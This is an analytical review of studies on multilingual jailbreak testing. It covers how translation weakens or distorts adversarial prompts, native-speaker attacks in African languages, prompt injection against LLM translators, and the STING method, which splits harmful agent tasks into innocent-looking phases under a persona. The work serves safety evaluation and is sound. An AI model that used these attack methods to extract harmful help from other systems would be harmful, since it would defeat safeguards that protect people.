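Translation preserves plain statements better than it preserves style. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had language models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. A judge model compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The pass mark was 80, so a text with one critical error failed.

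Averaged over 22 models and settings, 61.5% of the texts that tested basic meaning passed, compared with 56.4% of those that depended on politeness and formality and 30.8% of the informal ones, which used slang, idioms and shifts of register. In a separate set of deliberately difficult sentences, 35.3% of those with idioms and cultural metaphors passed, as did 39.2% of those with ambiguous words. Wordplay usually needs a word with two meanings, and the target language may have no word with the same two meanings.

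The weakest results came from the two chains with low-resource languages, one through Kiswahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic and the other through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, passed 78.5% of the texts on the African chain and 40.0% on the South American one, compared with an average of 97.0% on the high-resource chains. Sixteen of the 22 models averaged below 10% over the two low-resource chains. These chains are a harsher test than MM-ART, where each message is translated only once, always to or from English. But the results do show that how well a model translates German does not reliably predict how well it translates Guarani.

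The loss of style in translation matters most for attacks that rely on style to persuade. A request framed as banter between friends may become a stiff, odd question. Partly for this reason, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, paid people to translate their 363 adversarial prompts into Mexican Spanish. They argue that machine translation alters idiomatic language, which role-play and strategic framing rely on.

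Careful translation did not preserve the attacks' full effect. On text-only prompts, the average ASR for four commercial models was 28.8% in English and 23.1% in Spanish. An attack counted as a success if a native-speaking rater scored the answer above 1 on a five-point harm scale. Role-play became much less effective in Spanish. Ford and colleagues think that target models respond less to such rhetorical patterns in Spanish because they learnt them mainly from English. A faithful translation can therefore be a weaker attack, and a better translator would not fix that. Part of the difference may come from the raters, since separate panels scored the two languages.

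Translators can also leave some English in a prompt. In 2025, AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries tested two open models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that English names in the translated prompts produced mixed-language input and made the safety tests less effective. Although native speakers had validated the translations, the participants concluded that literal translation was not enough. In its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, likewise advises against relying only on machine-translated English tests.

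### When worse translation looks like a better attack

Extra translation can raise the measured ASR. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful English requests into 17 other languages in two ways. For the ordinary version, they ran each request through Google Translate once. For the other, they translated it into the target language, back into English and into the target language again, which gave it more of the traits of machine-translated text, or translationese.

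The targets were three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The second version did better in several languages that have a moderate amount of data. The ASR rose from 14% to 51% for Aya Expanse in Korean and from 15% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B in Hindi. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the changed phrasing makes the request harder for the target to recognise as harmful.

Mistranslation may also explain the higher ASR, because they counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. If three passes through a translator make a dangerous request harmless or meaningless, the target has nothing harmful to refuse, and its harmless answer raises the ASR. They discarded incoherent answers, but their filter checked only the language, characters and length, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would pass. The figures show that refusals fell, but they don't measure how much of the harmful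 meaning survived translation.

### Misreading the target's reply

Translating the target's replies back into English can mislead the attacker about whether the target refused. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would be impolite. In English, a polite Japanese refusal may look like hesitation, and the attacker may persist when it should change its approach. Replies in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial or suggestive harmful instructions. If the translation makes those instructions unclear, the attacker may mistake the reply for a refusal and abandon an approach that was working.

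Some replies are hard to translate. In the same tests, the models mixed other languages into their answers in every language except English and French, and produced more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. A translator may turn a garbled reply into fluent English, so the attacker can't tell that the original was garbled.

The English transcript also hides faults in the attacker's own messages, because it contains what the attacker wrote, not what the target received. Translating the sent version back into English would reveal a missing sentence, but it may not reveal the wrong tone. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that an unsuitable level of formality can disappear when the text is translated back. They also found that modern models usually reproduce awkward phrasing instead of repairing it, and that round trips rank translators reliably. A tester can therefore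 use round trips to choose a translator, but they don't guarantee that a particular Hindi prompt has the right form of address.

### Translators that refuse, soften or answer

Translation may also fail because language models with safety training often refuse to translate harmful text. *TukaBench* reports such refusals for Yorùbá. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports the same problem and works around it by using a safety classifier to flag unsafe texts and sending those to Google Cloud's translator, which seldom refuses.

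Whether a model refuses to translate a sentence can depend on the target language as well as the content. *MultiSlav* (2025) describes a translation test on ordinary sentences, a few of which touched on drugs, explosives or similar subjects. GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 0.55% of cases and PaLM 2 in 0.12%. A sentence about an apartment exploding was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target was Czech. Prompts written for red-teaming would presumably trigger such filters much more often. If a translator blocks more prompts in one language than another, the two test sets no longer contain the same attacks, and their ASRs are not comparable. Ford and colleagues' other reason for using human translators was that a commercial translator may moderate some categories of harm more than others.

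Extra training can reduce the refusals. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version they had fine-tuned on translation, using both to translate toxic posts from 17 languages into English. The fine-tuned version refused less in every language, and it translated every post in a sample that human annotators checked. But for low-resource languages, the fine-tuning sometimes made it harder for a classifier to recognise toxic posts from their translations, so a translator that never refuses may still lose the harmful meaning.

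Softening is harder to notice than a refusal because the output looks like a normal translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation for 1,600 languages, uses the term "deleted toxicity" for output with fewer toxic items than the source. The project concentrated on the opposite fault, added toxicity, because users mind it more. For a red-teamer, deleted toxicity is worse because it turns an attack into a milder request. Toxicity here means profanity and hateful or abusive language, so the measure would miss the loss of a key detail from a politely worded request for help with fraud. Implied harm is especially easy to lose. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), a study of Singapore's colloquial English, reports that preserving it remains difficult even with people involved in the process.

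A language model can also follow the instructions in a text instead of translating it. This is a particular risk with adversarial prompts, which often tell the model to play a part or follow certain rules. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, gave translation systems questions preceded by an instruction to answer them instead of translating them. General-purpose language models translated the text 48% of the time and answered the question 46% of the time. Commercial online translators translated it 76% of the time and answered 14% of the time. Without the added instruction, both groups translated more than 90% of the questions.

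A conventional translation service is the safer choice on both counts, and Amazon's team used one. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that sending test prompts to outside translators can leak sensitive material, which matters most for tests about weapons or cyberattacks.

### Languages the translator does not cover

Amazon Translate supports 75 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. A tester working in an unsupported language needs a different translation system, a language model (which may refuse), or a human translator.

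*Omnilingual MT* covers 1,600 languages, which narrows the gap considerably, but a system can list a language and still translate it badly. Language models also produce text in languages that their developers don't officially support, and the output can be useless. Qwen3-235B has no official support for Quechua or Amharic, and its standard version passed 0.2% of the texts on the low-resource chains that Skorobogat and colleagues tested.

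The pipeline is therefore least reliable in the same languages where direct generation is worst, because both depend on how much text exists in the language. Translation may still work better than direct generation there, since a dedicated translator can learn from pairs of matching sentences and only has to translate an argument that the attacker has already worked out in English.

### How errors build up over a conversation

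An MM-ART conversation gives the translator many chances to go wrong. The attacker sends five prompts, and it has to read four replies before writing the next message, which makes nine translation passes. (The fifth reply needs a tenth pass, but only for the judge.)

As an illustration, suppose that each pass keeps the point on which the persuasion depends with the same probability, and that the passes are independent. These probabilities are invented, not measured:

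| Chance that one pass keeps the point | Chance that all nine do |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% |
| 0.85 | 0.85⁹ ≈ 23% |

If each translation pass becomes ten points less reliable, the share of conversations that stay intact falls by almost two-thirds. A first-turn comparison like the one for Bengali covers only one of the nine passes, so a small loss there could grow large by the fifth turn.

The assumption of independence is crude, however. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025), which studies repeatedly translated text, reports that some sentences degrade quickly whichever system translates them. An attack built on a difficult idiom will probably meet the same problem in several turns, while a plainly worded one may translate without trouble. Suppose that every pass succeeds in half of the conversations, and that the success rate in the other half is 0.7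 per pass. The average success rate per pass is still 0.85, but about 52% of the conversations come through intact, instead of 23%.

But translation errors can also cause further errors. If the translator garbles the second prompt, the target answers the wrong question, and the attacker builds its third prompt on that answer. Translating the third prompt perfectly won't correct the mistake. The first message matters most in MM-ART. About 29% of first replies were refusals, and only 6.6% of those conversations later produced an unsafe reply, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. The researchers think this is because the refusal stays in the conversation, where the target rereads it. MM-ART does not rewrite a prompt after a refusal, so a clumsy translation of the first prompt could ruin all five turns.

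But an attack doesn't need all nine passes. It may work on the second turn, or the attacker may repeat a lost point in different words. In MM-ART, ASR rose by 29 percentage points between the first and fifth turns in Japanese and by 17 in English, so drift clearly did not ruin the Japanese conversations. However, this ASR is cumulative, so it can never fall, and each new prompt is another chance to succeed even if its wording has lost most of its persuasive force. Singhania and colleagues say they still need to evaluate whether the later prompts fit the conversation and the safety category.

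## What native speakers add to machine-translated attacks

If translation weakens an attack, a native speaker who repairs the wording should strengthen it. Marx and Dunaiski tested this in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. They sent machine-translated attacks to seven commercial models, then asked native speakers to attack three of those models. The speakers had a higher average success rate than the machine-translated attacks in every language. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether a jailbreak works in a low-resource language, but the study's English results cast doubt on that conclusion.

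### How the automated test worked

People wrote all the prompts in English, and Google Translate translated them into the four languages, so no attacker model was involved. The single prompts came from MultiJail. The conversations came from the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreak dataset (MHJ), a set of 537 English conversations where human testers jailbroke a model.

To remove bad translations, Marx and Dunaiski translated every prompt back into English and compared it with the original, using three standard metrics:

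- BLEU counts the word sequences that the two texts share, and only exact matches count.
- METEOR pairs up the words of the two texts, allowing for synonyms and different word endings, and takes word order into account.
- BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, which a language model produces.

For each metric and language, they set a threshold one standard deviation above the mean score. They kept only prompts that beat the threshold on all three metrics, which left 47 single prompts and 55 conversations, about 15% and 10% of the originals.

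The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so they were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. In the multi-turn test, a program sent each conversation's prompts in their original order, regardless of the target's replies.

### Single prompts mostly failed

The attack success rate (ASR) for the single prompts, meaning the share that drew a harmful answer, exceeded 10% only for DeepSeek-V3, which reached 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight prompts) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). Every target had its lowest rate in English. Across all the targets, language had no statistically significant effect on the share of harmful answers (p = 0.089), but it did affect how often answers were irrelevant or nonsensical.

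For Kiswahili, these rates are no clear decline from the 7.9% that Deng and colleagues found for plain requests in 2023.

Newer targets still give harmful answers to some single prompts in isiXhosa. *TukaBench* includes 100 harmful English prompts that native speakers put into each African language by correcting a machine translation. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and ASR is again the share of prompts that drew a harmful one:

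| Target | English | Kiswahili | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 11% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 8% | 27% |

Both studies include GPT-4o. Its rates for the corrected prompts, 9% and 11%, are close to the maximum of 10% for the machine-translated ones, so correcting the language may not have helped much. But the studies used different prompts and judges, and nobody checked GPT-4.1's isiXhosa judgements against human ones.

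### Conversations did much better

In the multi-turn test, ASR is the share of the 55 conversations that led to a harmful answer. The quality scores are averages over all the translated MHJ prompts before filtering.

| Language | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore | Average ASR | Range across targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | – | 72.7% | 52.7–83.6% |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 69.4% | 60.0–78.2% |
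| Kiswahili | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 62.3% | 41.8–70.9% |
| isiZulu | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 49.1% | 21.8–58.2% |
| isiXhosa | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 45.7% | 21.8–58.2% |

The languages rank in the same order on every measure. Marx and Dunaiski report that translation quality correlates with attack success at 0.87 when measured by BERTScore, 0.91 by METEOR and 0.92 by BLEU. They infer that success rates were low in isiZulu and isiXhosa because poor translation had garbled the prompts, and they note that the target models also gave more irrelevant and nonsensical answers in those two languages.

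The paper does not state how many data points the correlations rest on, but it may be as few as four, one per language. Using the four language averages in the table gives correlations of 0.94 for BERTScore and 0.87 for both METEOR and BLEU, close but not identical to the published values. Four points are very weak evidence, because if two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, a sample of four is equally likely to give any correlation from −1 to 1. A value at least as far from zero as 0.92 would therefore occur by chance 8% of the time. Treating each target separately would give 28 points, but still only four average quality scores.

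Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause. Afrikaans is closely related to English, so Google Translate and the target models probably both handle it better than isiXhosa. Translation quality and the target model's proficiency in the language rise together, and four languages are too few to separate the two effects.

### What back-translation scores miss

BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore are used here to compare two English texts, so they don't directly measure the quality of the isiXhosa that the target received. A mistake in translating it back into English can lower the score even if the isiXhosa was good, and a high score is little evidence that the isiXhosa was natural or had the right tone.

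BLEU can also penalise good translation. If "The man stole the car" comes back as "A guy took the vehicle", the meaning is intact but the only shared word is "the". If it comes back as "The man sold the car", four of the five words match but the meaning is wrong. A stiff, word-for-word translation is more likely than an idiomatic one to return to the original English wording, so a filter based on BLEU may favour the stiff version. METEOR and BERTScore penalise paraphrase less, but a prompt had to pass all three.

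A prompt that the translator left untranslated would get a perfect score because it would come back unchanged. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated safety and mathematics tests into 11 languages and found that 1.2% of the items they audited were still in English after passing the automatic format checks. Of the translations a model judge assessed, it rated 99.6% as faithful, but Al Sahili and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the meaning survived.

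The filter also complicates the paper's main argument. The paper treats the low isiXhosa rate as evidence of poor translation, but the 55 conversations had some of the best back-translation scores in each language. Either the translations were poor despite their high scores, in which case the correlations lose much of their value, or something else kept the rate down. The use of different thresholds for each language may partly explain the conflict. An isiXhosa prompt needed a BLEU score of only 0.60, which is below the Afrikaans average, so the best isiXhosa prompts could still have been worse than typical Afrikaans ones.

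### How much the native speakers gained

For the human test, Marx and Dunaiski recruited three native speakers per language, but only one for Kiswahili. Each speaker received the machine-translated first prompt of a conversation, corrected it and sent it to the target. They wrote the remaining prompts themselves, using the first five English prompts as a guide and adapting to the target's replies. They could send up to ten prompts and stopped once they considered an answer harmful. English speakers did the same without translation.

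| Language | Automated ASR | Human ASR | Gain (percentage points) | Lowest and highest tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 86.7% and 91.0% |
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 79.5% and 93.8% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 29.2% and 78.8% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 36.7% and 74.1% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | One tester |

(These figures come from the paper's results table. Its introduction misprints the isiZulu gain as 312.65%, and its conclusion gives gains of 28.6% and 30.6% for isiXhosa and isiZulu, which do not match the table.)

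The English row works as a control because translation could not have caused any of its 15.3-point gain. The automated test replayed a script written for a different model, even when the replies made the next prompt pointless. A person can rephrase after a refusal or follow up on a partial answer. The English gain came from this kind of adaptation, the testers' own skill, and the other differences between the two tests.

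Native-speaking isiXhosa testers gained 3 points less than the English testers, which widened the gap between the two languages from 27 points to 30. Testers also gained less than the English ones in isiZulu, by about 3 points, and in Kiswahili, by 14. If bad translation had been weakening the isiXhosa attacks, the isiXhosa testers should have gained more than the English ones, because they fixed the language as well as adapting to the replies.

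English gained more even though it had less room to improve. Human testers eliminated 56% of the failures in English, compared with 25% in isiZulu and 23% in isiXhosa.

Afrikaans is the only language that gained more than English, by 4.7 points. But it had the best machine translation, so under the paper's theory it should have gained the least. Marx and Dunaiski suggest that the Afrikaans speakers found more weak points by adapting to the conversation and using culturally relevant wording, an explanation that doesn't depend on repairing bad translations.

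Better wording may still have helped in isiXhosa. Adaptation may not be worth 15 points in every language, because a tester has less to work with if the target barely follows the conversation. In isiXhosa, adaptation might have added 5 points and better wording the other 7. But then the target's command of isiXhosa would matter as well as the translator's. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found that poor comprehension lowered the success rate in Yoruba.

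### Differences between the two columns

The automated averages cover seven targets, while the human averages cover only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. This probably exaggerates the gain from human testers in isiXhosa, because they attacked Grok, the easiest target for automated attacks (58.2%), but not Claude 3.5 Haiku, the hardest (21.8%). The other five targets averaged 48.0%. If GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were both at that average, the automated rate for the testers' three targets would be 51.4%, and the gain would shrink from 12.3 points to 6.6.

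The two tests were also scored differently. The human testers judged whether their own attacks had succeeded, while the team classified the automated conversations from English back-translations. The team also reviewed the responses in both tests, but a tester who wants an attack to work may be quicker to call an answer harmful.

The differences between speakers were larger than the average gains. One native isiZulu speaker succeeded 29.2% of the time and another 78.8%. The paper doesn't give the third tester's rate, but it would be about 77% if the average is a simple mean of the three. In that case, two testers beat the automated rate by almost 30 points, and the other fell 20 points short of it. The standard error across the three is about 16 points, larger than the 12.7-point average gain. For isiXhosa, the same calculation puts the third tester at about 63% and the standard error at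 11 points.

Marx and Dunaiski acknowledge that results depend on each tester's skill and strategy as well as on translation. They found the overall increase, from 59.8% to 75.8%, statistically significant, but the average includes English, and their test does not account for each person having held many of the conversations. The Kiswahili result is too uncertain to interpret because it appears to rest on 30 conversations by one person, which gives a margin of error of about 17 points.

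### The comparison that would isolate fluency

The human test changed the wording and the way the conversation was run at the same time. Separating their effects requires four conditions, and the study has only two of them:

| | Fixed script | Tester adapts to the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated wording | Automated test | Missing |
| Native speaker's wording | Missing | Human test |

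In the bottom-left condition, native speakers would correct the language of every prompt in the script without changing its content or strategy, and a program would send both versions to the same targets. The judges would not know which version had produced an answer. Any difference in ASR would then come from fluency. The top-right condition, in which a person adapts but writes through a translator, would show how much of the gain comes from adaptation alone.

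MultiJail includes a Kiswahili version by native speakers, but Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate for Kiswahili as well. They could have compared the two translations on single prompts by sending both versions of the same 47 prompts to all seven targets.

Other studies have made this comparison only for bare requests. Deng and colleagues found almost no difference between Google's translations and native speakers' when they tested ChatGPT, and Singhania and colleagues relied on that finding when they chose machine translation for their own tests. Ford and colleagues had two native speakers translate fixed prompts that included role-play and persuasion, and a third review the translations, but they had no machine-translated version to compare. *TukaBench* came closer, since its translators started from machine translations and recorded the errors they corrected, but it reports results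 only for the corrected prompts.

The largest related study compares well and badly translated prompts without changing any of them. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail prompts in ten languages, from 61 combinations of model and sampling settings. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Their model of whether an answer is safe is:

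P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

Here θ is how safe model j is in English, and δ is how much that changes in language l. β is how hard prompt i is to handle safely in English, and γ is the extra difficulty of language l as a whole. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. τ is the extra difficulty specific to prompt i in language l. A bad translation should make τ low if it weakens the attack and high if it helps the attack get past the target's defences.

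Native speakers rated 945 of the translations, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Their ratings had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01). For automatic metrics across all the languages, the correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality explains roughly 1% of the variation in τ. The targets handled better translations slightly more safely, contrary to Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion. The 40 translations with the worst ratings had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Some had serious errors, such as "hot-wire a car" translated as "warm a car".

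These results apply to short requests, where the wording matters least. Most of the translations were also good, which limits how strong any correlation could be. But 11% had noticeable problems or worse, so MultiJail's human translations are a less reliable standard than you would expect from their 97% target pass rate. Each prompt exists in only one version per language, so Zhang and colleagues could not test whether correcting a bad translation changes the answer.

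None of these studies tested both machine-translated and corrected versions of the same persuasive conversation on the same targets. Singhania and colleagues rejected human translation of whole conversations because it would take too long at the scale of their tests, but a smaller experiment would be affordable. *TukaBench* paid its translators $0.50 per prompt, and a correction without cultural adaptation took them four to six minutes. At those rates, correcting the first five prompts in each of the 55 conversations would cost about $140 per language and take 18 to 28 hours.

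## Planning in English and writing in the target language

A strong model can plan an attack in English while another model writes the messages in the target language. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated test based on this division of labour, called STING (Sequential Testing of Illicit N-step Goal execution).

In MM-ART, the attacker writes every message in English and a translation service translates it. STING's attacker receives an English plan but writes its messages and reads the target model's replies in the target language. It can therefore fit its wording to the conversation, and no translation step can distort its messages. But as in direct generation, the quality of the messages is limited by how well the attacker knows the language.

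### The four roles

STING tests agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search and email to carry out a task. Each attack runs like this:

1. The strategist, Gemini 3 Pro, takes a harmful goal and writes a plan in English. The plan has a persona with an innocent-looking reason for asking, and a series of phases that split the goal into smaller requests.
2. The attacker, Qwen3-Next-80B, plays the persona and writes a message in the target language to get the first phase done.
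3. After the target replies, the refusal detector decides whether the reply was a refusal and gives a reason.
4. If it was not a refusal, the phase-completion checker decides whether the target finished the phase, and explains its decision.
5. The attacker uses this feedback to try again, or moves on to the next phase.

Qwen3-Next also serves as both judges, the refusal detector and the completion checker. Unlike PAIR's attacker, STING's attacker receives feedback on whether the target refused or just did not finish the task, so it has less to infer from a reply in Telugu. The feedback seems reliable. Human annotators reviewed samples from all seven languages in the study and found that 98% of the refusals the detector reported were real and that it caught 93% of all refusals. The completion checker's figures were 99% and 94%.

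The attacker has up to ten plans for each task and ten turns for each plan, so it can send up to 100 messages per task. It stops as soon as the target completes every phase of one plan. The tasks come from AgentHarm, an existing collection of harmful jobs for agents. Talokar and colleagues used 44 of these jobs in four wordings each, for a total of 176 tasks.

### Two ways of scoring an attack

Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of the 176 tasks for which the target completed every phase of at least one plan, according to the completion checker.

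The AgentHarm score measures how much of a harmful task the target carried out, from 0 to 100. Each task has its own checks, such as whether the target used the right tools in the right order, entered suitable details and produced the intended effect. The team took the highest score that any plan reached on each task and averaged these scores over all the tasks.

In English, STING achieved much higher AgentHarm scores than a single harmful prompt against most targets. The score rose from 35.1 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next, which also served as a target, from 24.3 to 34.1 for GPT-5.1, and from 45.9 to 50.9 for Gemini 3 Flash.

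The design of the attack mattered a great deal even when the same model wrote it. X-Teaming, an earlier multi-turn method, scored 27.0 against Qwen3-Next when Qwen3-Next played all its roles, compared with 67.8 for STING with the same number of plans. However, X-Teaming was designed for chatbots and did not have Gemini 3 Pro as a planner.

### Similar scores in seven languages

The seven languages were English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, a language of southern India. Talokar and colleagues describe Urdu and Telugu as the lowest-resource of the group. Each cell gives the AgentHarm score, then the ASR:

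| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.6 / 85.2% | 33.8 / 44.3% | 50.9 / 59.7% |
| Chinese | 75.1 / 85.2% | 31.8 / 46.6% | 51.0 / 60.2% |
| French | 72.0 / 89.2% | 37.6 / 50.6% | 50.6 / 64.2% |
| Ukrainian | 75.0 / 84.7% | 37.0 / 50.6% | 51.8 / 65.9% |
| Hindi | 77.6 / 83.0% | 39.8 / 52.8% | 53.2 / 65.3% |
| Urdu | 76.4 / 88.6% | 36.5 / 46.6% | 53.1 / 68.8% |
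| Telugu | 74.1 / 80.1% | 40.5 / 49.4% | 51.2 / 61.4% |

The AgentHarm score was slightly higher in Telugu than in English for all three targets. Most differences between languages are small compared with the margins of error, which are about ±4 to 6 points for the English scores. In *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where he works, Tarun calls the rates "remarkably similar" across the seven languages.

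Similar totals could still hide a slower attack, because an attacker with ten plans can afford several failures. Talokar and colleagues therefore also estimated a hazard ratio for each language. The hazard is the chance that the next plan succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed, and the ratio compares it with the hazard in English for the same goals. A ratio below 1 means that the target was harder to break than in English. For Telugu, the 95% confidence intervals were:

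- 0.44 to 0.74 for Qwen3-Next
- 0.87 to 1.69 for GPT-5.1
- 0.72 to 1.37 for Gemini 3 Flash

Only Qwen3-Next was clearly harder to break in Telugu. The same attacker wrote the Telugu messages for all three targets, so if its Telugu had been the main problem, the other two should have been harder to break as well. Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and attribute the difference mostly to Qwen3-Next's faulty use of tools. It called the tools that the AgentHarm checks look for, but the results did not satisfy the request.

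This explanation is plausible but not certain. On harmless versions of the tasks, Qwen3-Next scored 76.2 in Telugu and 79.2 in English, a difference within the margin of error. There is better evidence of a weakness in Telugu from a related task, turning questions into database queries. *IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth et al., 2026) tested four models on this task and found that average accuracy fell from 64.6% in English to 51.8% in Telugu, the largest drop among the six Indian language variants tested.

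STING's stopping rule may also have inflated the Telugu score. When plans keep failing, the target receives more of them, and the team keeps the highest score from any plan, so a weaker attack can reach the same AgentHarm score by taking more attempts. The hazard ratio corrects for extra plans but not for extra turns within a plan, so an attacker that needed three turns to make itself understood in Telugu would look as effective as one that needed a single turn.

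Badly written attacks could also succeed because the target is weakly defended in that language, as may have happened in MM-ART. If these agents are easier to attack in Telugu than in English, that could make up for poorer messages from the attacker.

EPFL's article adds that attackers who switched languages between the stages of an attack could be dramatically more successful, but the published figures do not come from a test of this. Talokar and colleagues pooled separate runs, counting a task as a success if the attack worked in any of the seven languages. This raised ASR to 98.9% for Qwen3-Next, 77.3% for GPT-5.1 and 81.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But pooling also gave the attacker seven times as many attempts, and extra attempts in English would have raised the rate too.

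### Planning in the target language instead

Planning in English could have a cost. A persona that is believable in English may seem odd in Hindi, and English instructions make a model more likely to drift into English, as Marchisio and colleagues found. To check, Talokar and colleagues had the strategist write its plans in French, Hindi or Telugu, and compared the AgentHarm scores:

| Target | Language | English plan | Native-language plan | Change |
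|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | French | 67.1 | 68.7 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-Next | Hindi | 73.4 | 71.2 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | Telugu | 71.1 | 69.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | French | 46.3 | 47.1 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Hindi | 48.7 | 47.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Telugu | 46.6 | 44.5 | −2.1 |

No score changed by more than 2.2 points. These scores are lower than those in the earlier table because the attacker appears to have had five plans per task here, not ten. This comparison has no margins of error, but the margins with five plans in English were 4.5 points for Qwen3-Next and 5.8 for Gemini 3 Flash, so all six differences could easily be noise. The attacker used both kinds of plan on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could have detected smaller effects, but the team reports only the averages.

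A tester therefore seems to lose little by planning in English, at least for these three languages. The result is much weaker evidence about fluency, because Qwen3-Next wrote the messages in both conditions. Gemini 3 Pro probably writes good Telugu, but a planner with a poor command of the target language would risk more by planning in it, so English is the safer choice for a language like isiXhosa.

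### Weakening one role after another

The nearest thing to a test of writing skill is an experiment in which the team replaced STING's models with weaker ones, step by step. The target was always Qwen3-Next, with five plans per task. The figures are AgentHarm scores:

| Set-up | English | Ukrainian | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 67.9 | 70.1 | 71.1 | 69.7 |
| Weaker judges | 70.7 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
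| Weaker judges and attacker | 67.8 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 70.2 |
| Weaker judges, attacker and strategist | 55.7 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 58.8 |

Replacing the judge and then the attacker with Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, barely changed the average. Then replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Qwen3.5-27B as the strategist lowered the average by more than 11 points. Talokar and colleagues conclude that plan quality is the main bottleneck.

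Switching to a smaller attacker lowered the English score by 2.9 points and raised the Telugu score by 2.2. Both changes are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the switch hurt Telugu more. If fluency were the main limit, the Telugu score should have fallen further than the English one, since small models tend to lose more of their ability in languages with less data. Switching to a weaker strategist lowered the score by about the same amount in both languages, 12.1 points in English and 12.5 in Telugu.

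The team also looked at why plans from the weaker strategist, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse. A good plan should divide the job into distinct steps, so they measured how often two phases of the same plan led the target to use entirely different tools. This happened in 63.2% of pairs in English and 53.5% in Telugu for Gemini 3 Pro's plans, compared with 53.3% and 42.1% for Qwen3.5-27B's. Both models' plans averaged a little over three phases, so the weaker one seems to have divided the work less cleanly.

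For both strategists, the phases overlapped more in Telugu, even though every plan was in English. The plans may have lost some structure when the attacker turned them into Telugu messages, or when the target acted on those messages. The greater overlap did not lower the Telugu score.

The experiment makes planning look more important than writing partly because it weakened planning more. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the strongest models of its time, and a 27-billion-parameter open model is much weaker. The two attackers are much closer in ability because they come from the same family and each uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, although one has 80 billion in total and the other 30 billion. An attacker that could barely write Telugu might have caused a much larger drop.

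The team also made the replacements cumulatively and never paired the weaker strategist with the original attacker, so the results don't show whether a good attacker can make up for a poor plan. A strong plan may have compensated for the smaller attacker's mistakes.

### What is known about the Telugu messages

Human reviewers checked the judges' decisions but did not rate the attacker's messages for fluency, so the quality of Qwen3-Next's Telugu is unknown. The only evidence comes from two automatic measures. The team compared messages written for the same phase of the same English plan:

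| Language | Tokens relative to English | Similarity to the English message |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 4.97 | 0.509 |
| Urdu | 2.32 | 0.656 |
| Hindi | 2.94 | 0.696 |
| Chinese | 0.98 | 0.727 |
| Ukrainian | 1.85 | 0.734 |
| French | 1.32 | 0.751 |

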